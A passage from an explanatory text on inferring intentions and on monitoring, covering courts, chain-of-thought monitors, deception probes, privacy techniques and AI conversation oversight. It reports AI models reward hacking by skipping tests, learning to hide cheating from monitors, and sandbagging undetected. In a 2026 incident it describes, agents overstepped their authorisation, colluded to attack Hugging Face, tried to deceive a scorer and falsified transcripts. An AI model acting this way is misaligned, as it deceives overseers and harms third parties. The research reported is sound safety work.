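### How courts infer intention

Courts judge intentions too, and may send someone to prison as a result. They usually start with an act that has already happened and ask which intention best explains it.

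In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer went hunting on an air force bombing range and took three tons of spent practice bomb casings, which he sold for 84 dollars. The government charged him with stealing its property. He said he thought the casings were abandoned. They had been rusting in heaps, and he had loaded them in daylight and readily told investigators what he had done. The trial judge treated the taking itself as proof of criminal intent. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury should have considered all the circumstances and decided what Morissette intended.

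A court has several advantages over an airport officer when judging intentions. It can compare the accused's explanation with physical evidence and witness testimony, and the accused can challenge the case against them. It also considers far fewer people, most of whom somebody already had reason to suspect, so the low base rate that undermines screening is less of a problem. A criminal court must also acquit if a reasonable doubt remains. Courts still make mistakes, but their procedures give them more chances to notice them. However, they usually act too late to prevent the harm.

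### Reading an AI agent's reasoning

A chain of thought is more informative than a pulse rate because the model uses it to work out what to do. If a model writes that a task is hard and that it could skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them. Models learn to write from human text, so people can often follow their reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps a monitor. They were training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model on programming tasks. The model had to add features to software so that it passed automated tests, and it found two ways to pass without doing the work. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or cause the tests to be skipped.

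The researchers used an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. One version read only the agent's actions and final output, and the other read its reasoning as well. The table shows each version's recall.

| Form of cheating | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both forms together | 60% | 95% |

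The improvement came with few extra false alarms. About 81% of the first monitor's flags and 77% of the second's were right, and both figures may be too low because flags for other kinds of cheating were counted as wrong. The figures would be lower if cheating were rare, but these two tricks had spread to nearly every task.

The action record also contained the evidence. Baker and colleagues identified the true cases by searching the agent's code for telltale phrases, so a simple search of the actions could have caught every one of them once someone knew what to look for. The reasoning was valuable because it helped the monitor detect tricks that nobody had listed in advance. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and it also caught rarer tricks, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were weak.

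### When training punishes suspicious reasoning

If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, a developer might want to penalise the model during training for writing one. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. The model was able to edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed any original test.

Without the penalty, the model cheated more as training went on. The cheating was explicit in its reasoning, and a monitor that read only that reasoning eventually caught nearly every case. With the penalty, the model at first became more capable without cheating more. After further training, its reasoning looked harmless, but it still cheated at a significant rate.

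Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point for a solution that passes the tests, loses 1 point for suspicious reasoning, and can solve 30% of the tasks honestly.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Writes down a plan to cheat, then cheats | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down a plan | 1 |

Training reinforces whichever of the model's attempts score well. As long as the model always writes down its plans, honest work scores best. Once it happens to cheat without writing down its plan, training reinforces that instead. This can happen even if the model had no prior wish to deceive the monitor. A company that disciplines employees for incriminating emails may likewise end up with fewer such emails and just as much fraud.

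Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. They call this a "monitorability tax". Avoiding all such pressure is hard, because a developer may want reasoning that is polite enough to show to users or short enough to be cheap. Even repairing only the tasks where the monitor finds cheating might favour cheating that the monitor can't detect, though Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this.

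### Measuring whether the reasoning stays readable

OpenAI has since developed ways to measure how much a model's reasoning reveals. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. They can see what the model does without the hint, whereas a grant fund can't see what a bribed donor would have done without the bribe. In a process test, the monitor has to identify which of several known solutions to a problem the model used. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats.

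Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero. They found that monitors with access to the reasoning did considerably better than those given only the actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's training by trial and error, at the scale it then used, did not noticeably reduce the scores. OpenAI later released test data and code so that other developers could measure their own models.

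A monitor with a good view of the reasoning can still misread it. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. The monitor had to flag replies that the cue had influenced. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the measure of excessive flagging reached 54.7%. This measure multiplies the share of all replies flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer, so it is not a false-positive rate, but the monitor must have flagged at least 54.7% of that model's replies. Models of this family switched to the suggested answer only about 20% to 27% of the time, so roughly half the flags or more were probably wrong.

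Outsiders may also have worse evidence than the developer. Some companies hide a model's internal reasoning, so a customer can only ask the model to explain its steps in the visible answer. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (ICML 2026) compared the two kinds of reasoning in six models. In one experiment, models that knew they were being monitored tried to do badly on a task without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8% of attempts when it reasoned internally and 47% when it reasoned in the visible answer, where it tended not to state its intention explicitly.

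At least one major model's internal reasoning is less revealing than that of earlier models. OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

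OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests where researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate is reassuring only if OpenAI can count violations without relying on the model's reasoning, because a model whose reasoning reveals less could otherwise seem better behaved than it is.

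Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the method until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to help create an industry standard.

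### Probes for deception

A model's activations might reveal deception even if the model does not write its plan down. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it processed simple factual statements under instructions to be either honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe in more realistic situations, including one in which the model hid insider trading from its manager.

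The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did not consider it a robust defence. The 1% figure came from conversations unrelated to deception, so the false-positive rate could be higher when an honest model discusses fraud or plays a villain in a story. As with the collusion probes, some of the apparent success may also come from recognising an instruction.

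Later tests included harder cases. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collected almost 73,000 honest and dishonest replies from four models. Existing detectors consistently missed some types of lie, especially where the transcript alone did not show whether the model was lying. A probe would be most useful in those cases, since a monitor that reads only text can't settle them. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) measured how much a monitor improves when it has access to the model's activations as well as the text. The gains were small, though the researchers found them encouraging.

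### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed what investigators can learn from these kinds of evidence outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

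About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems and copied private code. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are comparable in scale, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

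Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as a technical report by OpenAI.

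The agents' actions gave an early warning on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced this to a test in which agents were already using the package store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

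An alarm based only on actions had therefore been correct two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. More intrusive monitoring would not necessarily have solved that problem.

The action record also showed which systems the agents entered, but not why they entered them. An agent that copies private data might be looking for answers to its test, stealing something valuable or preparing to do damage.

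Unlike the owners of the two petrol stations, these agents had put their agreement in writing, and their messages left little doubt that they were working together. The agents assigned tasks, shared stolen passwords and asked permission before risky steps. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents also asked those with little time left to sacrifice their own chances of success in experiments that might help the others.

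The messages were less reliable evidence of who had written them, because any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another, and some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR could identify most authors by finding the action that created each message.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were ones that no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898), and some of them were probably impossible. This suggests that agents looked for help, and for ways to cheat, mainly when they could not succeed honestly.

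### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' reasoning contained an explanation that would have been hard to guess. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They were trying to deceive that scorer, although OpenAI's test had no such check.

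METR concludes that the agents probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator who knew only the agents' actions and the real rules of the test might have ruled this out, since the agents already had answers that would pass. Investigators cannot determine an agent's goals from its behaviour alone, and in this case they would also have needed to know that the agents held a false belief about the test.

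METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Most of the 100 expressed several motives.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
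| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were classified as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or earlier records, but METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both descriptions have some support, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain a solution as well as clues about scoring. The motive is therefore only probable, even with access to the agents' reasoning.

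There is better evidence that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Morissette claimed he had made an honest mistake about what he was allowed to take, but METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. A few agents refused to join or limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

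### Falsified transcripts

The agents' interest in the imaginary scorer also led them to falsify the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to replace a command's real output. METR found such falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. Its search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher.

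All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests of the method. METR found none that an agent had used to conceal a larger operation, though a successful concealment might have left no trace. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. That seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless METR and OpenAI are referring to different logs.

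The agents' reasoning helped expose the tampering, because they wrote about their tests in it and celebrated when the tests worked. They showed little interest in falsifying this reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to expect a scorer to read them. The agents had gained some control over the log of their actions, so their reasoning became a check on the log.

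An agent's written reasoning may still leave out some of its intentions. METR found frequent plans to evade automatic security checks but only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans. Such attempts may have been rare, or the agents may not have written them down.

### Limits of the investigation

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR could not read them all, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were investigating. For example, one played down an agent's use of a misleading description to submit malicious code. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its assistants but could not rule it out.

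METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It could not question the research model behind most of the attack, and it did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published text. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

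*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended that developers keep information such as agents' reasoning for investigators. Without that information, METR could have reconstructed much of the attack and the cooperation behind it, but probably not the mistaken belief about the scorer.

### Would a reasoning monitor have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have detected the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff now have 30 minutes after such an alert to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

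The claim is plausible because so many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and its report includes no false-positive rate. If 30,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly raised its most serious alert for one in 1,000, staff would have 30 false alerts to investigate. They might then dismiss a real one, as they did in June.

The monitor examines actions as well as reasoning, so its success would not show how much reading the reasoning had helped. OpenAI separately tested a system that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Neither system was in place during the July test. Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so a monitor that would have worked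 on the July agents may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour.

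## How privacy techniques limit what a monitor can detect

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI could read everything they wrote without intruding on a customer. Most monitors handle other people's data, and several techniques let them use it without seeing all of it. Like anonymous one-per-person tokens and secret ballots, these techniques protect honest people by withholding evidence, which also hides some abuse.

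### Adding noise to the records

Suppose a fund wants to know how common bribery is without learning who took a bribe. Each donor's app records whether a project owner reimbursed her. Before the app sends the fund a yes or a no, it has a 26.9% chance of reversing the answer. A yes therefore proves little about any one donor, but the fund can still estimate how many donors took bribes. If 1,000 of 10,000 donors took one, the fund should receive about 3,150 yes answers, compared with 2,690 if nobody did.

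This procedure satisfies differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can affect what others see. Take any two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

P(output in S, given one set of records) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given the other)

A smaller ε means more privacy. In the example ε is 1, because 73% is about e (2.718) times 27%.

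The limit on detection follows directly. A monitor that sees only the output has to choose some set S of outputs to flag. If the person is honest in one set of records and abusive in the other, the two probabilities are the monitor's false-positive rate and its recall, so

recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives this limit, together with a companion that applies the same argument to the outputs the monitor doesn't flag:

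1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − recall)

With ε at 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall can't exceed 0.27%, although the total variation bound alone would allow about 46%. In the bribery example, a fund that flagged every yes would catch 73% of the bribed donors but also flag 27% of the honest ones. To reduce false positives to 0.1%, it would have to flag only one in 269 yes answers, chosen at random, and would catch 0.27% of the bribed donors.

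Groups get less protection than individuals. If k people change their behaviour together, we can change their records one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so for the whole group ε becomes kε. The table keeps ε at 1 and false positives at 0.1%. Its last column assumes that the fund publishes a project's number of donors plus Laplace noise, a common choice, and that the monitor knows the exact number of honest donors.

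| People in the ring | Limit on recall | Recall of the best test on the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 77% |

For seven people, the first inequality gives an upper bound of 110%, which restricts nothing, so the 99.9% comes from the companion inequality. The same noise can therefore hide a lone cheater almost completely but leave a ring of seven detectable.

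The limit caps what a monitor can detect but doesn't guarantee that it will detect anything. A procedure that publishes pure noise satisfies the definition for every ε and reveals no abuse. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that some less extreme procedures also allow less detection than the limit permits. A real monitor also doesn't know how many honest donors to expect. If a project's support normally varies by dozens of people from round to round, seven extra donors won't stand out even in the exact count.

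A fund can raise ε to help the monitor, but this weakens honest donors' privacy. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) shows that at an ε of 5 or more, someone trying to infer one person's data could have error rates close to zero. Repeated releases have a similar effect because their values of ε add up. After five weekly reports with an ε of 1 each, the limit for one persistent cheater rises to 15%, the same as for a ring of five in a single report.

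The better fix is to use the noisy statistics to decide which projects to investigate. Outsiders see only the noisy figures, and a few investigators can open a project's original records if its figures look strange. The privacy guarantee then no longer protects that project's donors from the investigators, but it still protects everyone else. Someone who cheats alone will rarely trigger an investigation, so the fund needs another way to find them, such as a tip.

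### Adding up updates without seeing them

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its many owners, such as hospitals. Each owner, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a server an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the model's numbers. Because an update can reveal information about the client's data, many systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

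Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each have an update consisting of a single number. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 3, and B and C choose 6.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10, +3 | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10, +6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | −3, −6 | −4 |
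| Sum | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right sum. Real systems draw the masks at random from a huge range, so each masked number is meaningless by itself. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server's total is 20, which includes 9 from masks that C's number would have cancelled. To prepare for this, the hospitals give each other pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks. If enough hospitals remain, they can help the server remove the 9.

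A poisoned update, which a client designs to damage the model or plant a hidden flaw in it, gets the same protection as a genuine one. If C sends 500 instead of 5, the server can tell from the sum of 511 that something is wrong, but not which hospital caused it. A subtler change, such as one that makes the model misread a particular kind of scan, may not show in the sum.

A server that saw the individual updates could use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. For updates of 4, 5, 7 and 500, it gives 6. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), this method can tolerate up to half of the clients being malicious, but encrypting the updates makes traditional checks hard to apply.

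Clients can instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that their hidden update lies within a permitted range. If the range is −10 to 10, C can't produce a proof for 500. It can still send −10, which reduces the sum from 16 to 1. With 1,000 hospitals, one dishonest client could shift the average by no more than 0.02, so a range proof works well when few clients are dishonest. An attacker who can register hundreds of fake hospitals could still shift the average much further.

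Real updates contain many numbers, and the proof usually limits their combined size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds that a client could also prove that it carried out a training step correctly, although developers tend to keep the proofs simple to save clients computing time. Such a proof would not show whether the training data was genuine, so a client that followed the procedure perfectly on falsified scans would still pass.

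Dishonest clients can also try to disrupt the sum by departing from the protocol. *Armadillo* (2025) proves that its design withstands any coalition up to a set fraction of the clients. Each client encrypts its update, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and a smaller secure sum of the clients' keys decrypts the total. When the design is combined with range proofs, the coalition can do little except send false values within the range.

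Two other designs try to judge the content of an update as well as its size. *SLVR* (2025) has clients jointly compute statistics over their private data to check an update against real examples that none of them reveals. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) compares the directions of updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The aggregator excludes updates that fall below a threshold and publishes a proof that it applied the rule correctly. The proof doesn't reveal the updates, or even how many clients the aggregator rejected. This hides the updates from outside auditors but not from the aggregator, which needs them to construct the proof.

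In that paper's tests, the filter kept the loss of accuracy low under several kinds of poisoning. But comparing updates with each other favours the majority, as some of the methods for detecting fake accounts did. The filter might reject an honest update from a children's hospital because it differs from all the others, and accept a malicious one that a careful attacker has made similar to the rest.

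### Messages that only the recipient can read

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys to a message. The messaging company carries the encrypted text and still sees metadata, such as who wrote to whom, when and how often. If the project owner offers her 25 friends 10 dollars each in an encrypted chat, the company can see that she wrote to 25 people but can't read the offer.

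How much this matters depends on the kind of abuse. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Pfefferkorn surveyed 13 people at 11 companies and organisations, including WhatsApp, in 2021. She asked which of three methods was most useful to their service for detecting each kind of abuse. The table leaves out respondents who didn't know or gave no ranking.

| Abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports |
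|---|---|---|---|
| Images of child sexual abuse | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other exploitation of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Nine of the services analysed metadata to detect abuse, and all nine used it against bots and spam. They all looked at account names, internet addresses and how often an account acted. A monitor would need much the same evidence to detect one person behind many accounts, so encryption probably hides Sybil attacks less well than it hides what people say to each other.

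The survey was small, drew partly on Pfefferkorn's own contacts, and did not define "most useful". Some services couldn't scan messages, so they were unlikely to prefer scanning. Among the nine that did scan, scanning ranked first only for child abuse images, phishing and malware, and grooming. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so scanning might do better today.

User reports work under encryption because the recipient can read the message and pass it on. The company then has to know that she didn't invent it. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in Messenger, solves this:

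1. The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to calculate a fingerprint of the message. It puts the key inside the encrypted message and the fingerprint outside.
2. The company can't work out the message from the fingerprint. It adds a tag, made with its own secret, that ties the fingerprint to the sender and the time.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that the fingerprint matches. If it doesn't, the app rejects the message.
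4. If the recipient reports the message, her app sends the company the text, the key, the fingerprint and the tag. The company recalculates the fingerprint and checks its own tag.

With message franking, the sender can't deny a reported message, the recipient can't forge one, and the company learns nothing about messages that nobody reports. But franking doesn't establish that a message broke any rule. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable, according to Pfefferkorn.

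Reports also depend on somebody wanting to complain. A victim of harassment often does, but the bribed friends all gain from keeping quiet, as do people who willingly exchange images of child abuse. For those cases, governments and child-protection groups have pressed for client-side scanning, in which software on the device checks content before the app encrypts it.

The software typically compares a fingerprint of each image with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. This can detect material that no participant would report, but it puts a monitor that reads intentions on every user's phone. Whoever controls the list also decides which images the software detects. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for photos that users upload to its iCloud storage, then suspended the plan a few weeks later after protests.

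More than 600 scientists argued against indiscriminate scanning in an open letter that TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes. They say current fingerprinting methods are easy to evade and can lead to false accusations. For new images and for grooming, they say nobody can currently build a reliable system with an error rate below a few percent. If a service carried a billion images a day, 10,000 of them illegal, a scanner with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag about 10 million. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that works to remove such illegal images from the internet, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works. A colleague said limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake because the problem is so large.

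The European Union has argued over this since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to scan for child abuse material and grooming. The European Parliament excluded encrypted services from its version in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

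A temporary EU rule that let companies scan messages voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026. The EU restored it in July, until April 2028. The renewed rule does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages or scanning on the device, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. A person must also confirm a suspected case before a company forwards it to the authorities.

The permanent law was still unsettled at the start of December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of it. But a proposal from Ireland, the current chair, which leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German news report *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* says the German Bar Association warned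 that this could permit scanning on the device. The Parliament wanted compulsory orders aimed at suspects instead of permanent voluntary scanning. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December but were far from certain to do so.

The Parliament's approach would make each flag more reliable, because abuse is much more common among suspects than among all users. But the authorities would need a reason to suspect a person before reading her messages. If she uses encryption, that reason would have to come from metadata, a report or ordinary police work.

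### Conversations with AI models

An AI company normally receives its users' conversations in readable form, so it has to decide how much of them its staff should see and how long to keep them. It can limit what staff see by showing them only summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this.

In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. An analyst might see that many people ask for help with job applications, but not who they are. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the final descriptions. On about 19,500 artificial conversations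 with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

The minimum group size protects lone abusers as well as honest people with unusual problems. If the minimum were 50 conversations, someone who owned 25 accounts and used each once would not appear in the results. Clio also can't determine what users intend, and it isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

To address this, Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections when its safety staff use it. In this mode, Clio keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can link results to accounts, though only a few authorised people may see the results. Clio used this way found a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed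 them. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find false alarms in Anthropic's other monitors, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Clio's designers relied on tests to assess its privacy because they found it hard to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy to written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from this kind of summary. A minimum group size also depends on reliable identity checks to protect privacy. Someone who opened 49 accounts and imitated a stranger's likely questions might create a group that includes the stranger's conversation and meets a minimum of 50.

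Keeping conversations for only a short time is another way to limit exposure. Some business customers arranged for zero data retention, under which the AI company deletes prompts and replies as soon as it has processed them. A monitor can still check each exchange as it happens, but can't compare it with earlier ones.

Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and began keeping their conversations for 30 days because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks are visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Spying campaigns, like the one that split its work into harmless-looking tasks,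 are another example. An attacker can partly evade the 30-day window by working slowly. Someone who sends one variation a day never has more than 30 on record, but needs most of a year to make 300 attempts.

Under this policy, staff can read a stored conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag. Every access goes into a log that reviewers can't alter. Many customers still objected, particularly those in regulated industries that have to control who sees their data. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, blocked requests to the new models from customers who had not agreed to share data with the provider.

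OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges. OpenAI receives the category and severity of any alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversation to appeal. OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

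CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic announced a replacement for the 30-day rule less than three months after introducing it. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is for eligible businesses and can store conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Software reviews a rolling window of them and sends any flags to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce this in stages from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until then. Both companies therefore still think a monitor needs a history of conversations, but they now accept that someone else can hold it.

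Such a program, like a probe that passes on only a score, can read everything and still reveal very little to the company's staff. Customers still have to trust that the program reports nothing else, and sealed hardware can provide some assurance. In confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Through remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A customer can withhold her encryption keys unless auditors have examined that program.

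*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. If nobody at the company can read a flagged conversation, the company can't tell whether the flag was a mistake unless the customer shares the conversation. Every update to the monitor also changes the program that the customer agreed to trust, so the company may have to wait for another audit before it can respond to a new kind of attack.

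The two companies' systems also differ in who can act on an alert. Sending flags to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's credentials or an employee is misusing the model, because the customer wants to stop both, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can at least use its signal to cut off such a customer, though the signal is much weaker evidence than the conversations themselves. If each customer's conversations stay in separate storage, an attack spread over accounts at several companies may not be visible to any of them.

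## Deciding how much a monitor may see

Encryption and sealed software change who can read private evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether a monitor should use that evidence. The arguments are about people's rights, how much abuse a monitor would catch, and how people behave once they know what it can see.

### The case for watching only actions

Human rights law protects thoughts more strongly than acts. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. The UN committee that oversees the treaty said in 1993 that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts. Private messages get weaker protection, because the right to privacy allows interference that is lawful and justified. The treaty binds states, not grant funds, but it suggests that questioning donors about their motives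 needs more justification than checking their payments.

Monitoring can also have a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs, between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were 19% lower after the revelations than before. Penney also fitted a trend to each period, with and without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza.

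| | All 48 articles | Without the Hamas article |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall in monthly views | 995,085 | 693,617 |
| Fall as a share of May 2013 views | 34% | 24% |
| Trend afterwards | No significant change | From a rise of 41,421 a month to a fall of 26,092 |

The immediate fall is large with or without one particular article, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving that article out. Penney compared these articles with others less likely to worry readers, but had no true control group because the revelations could have affected everyone. When 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

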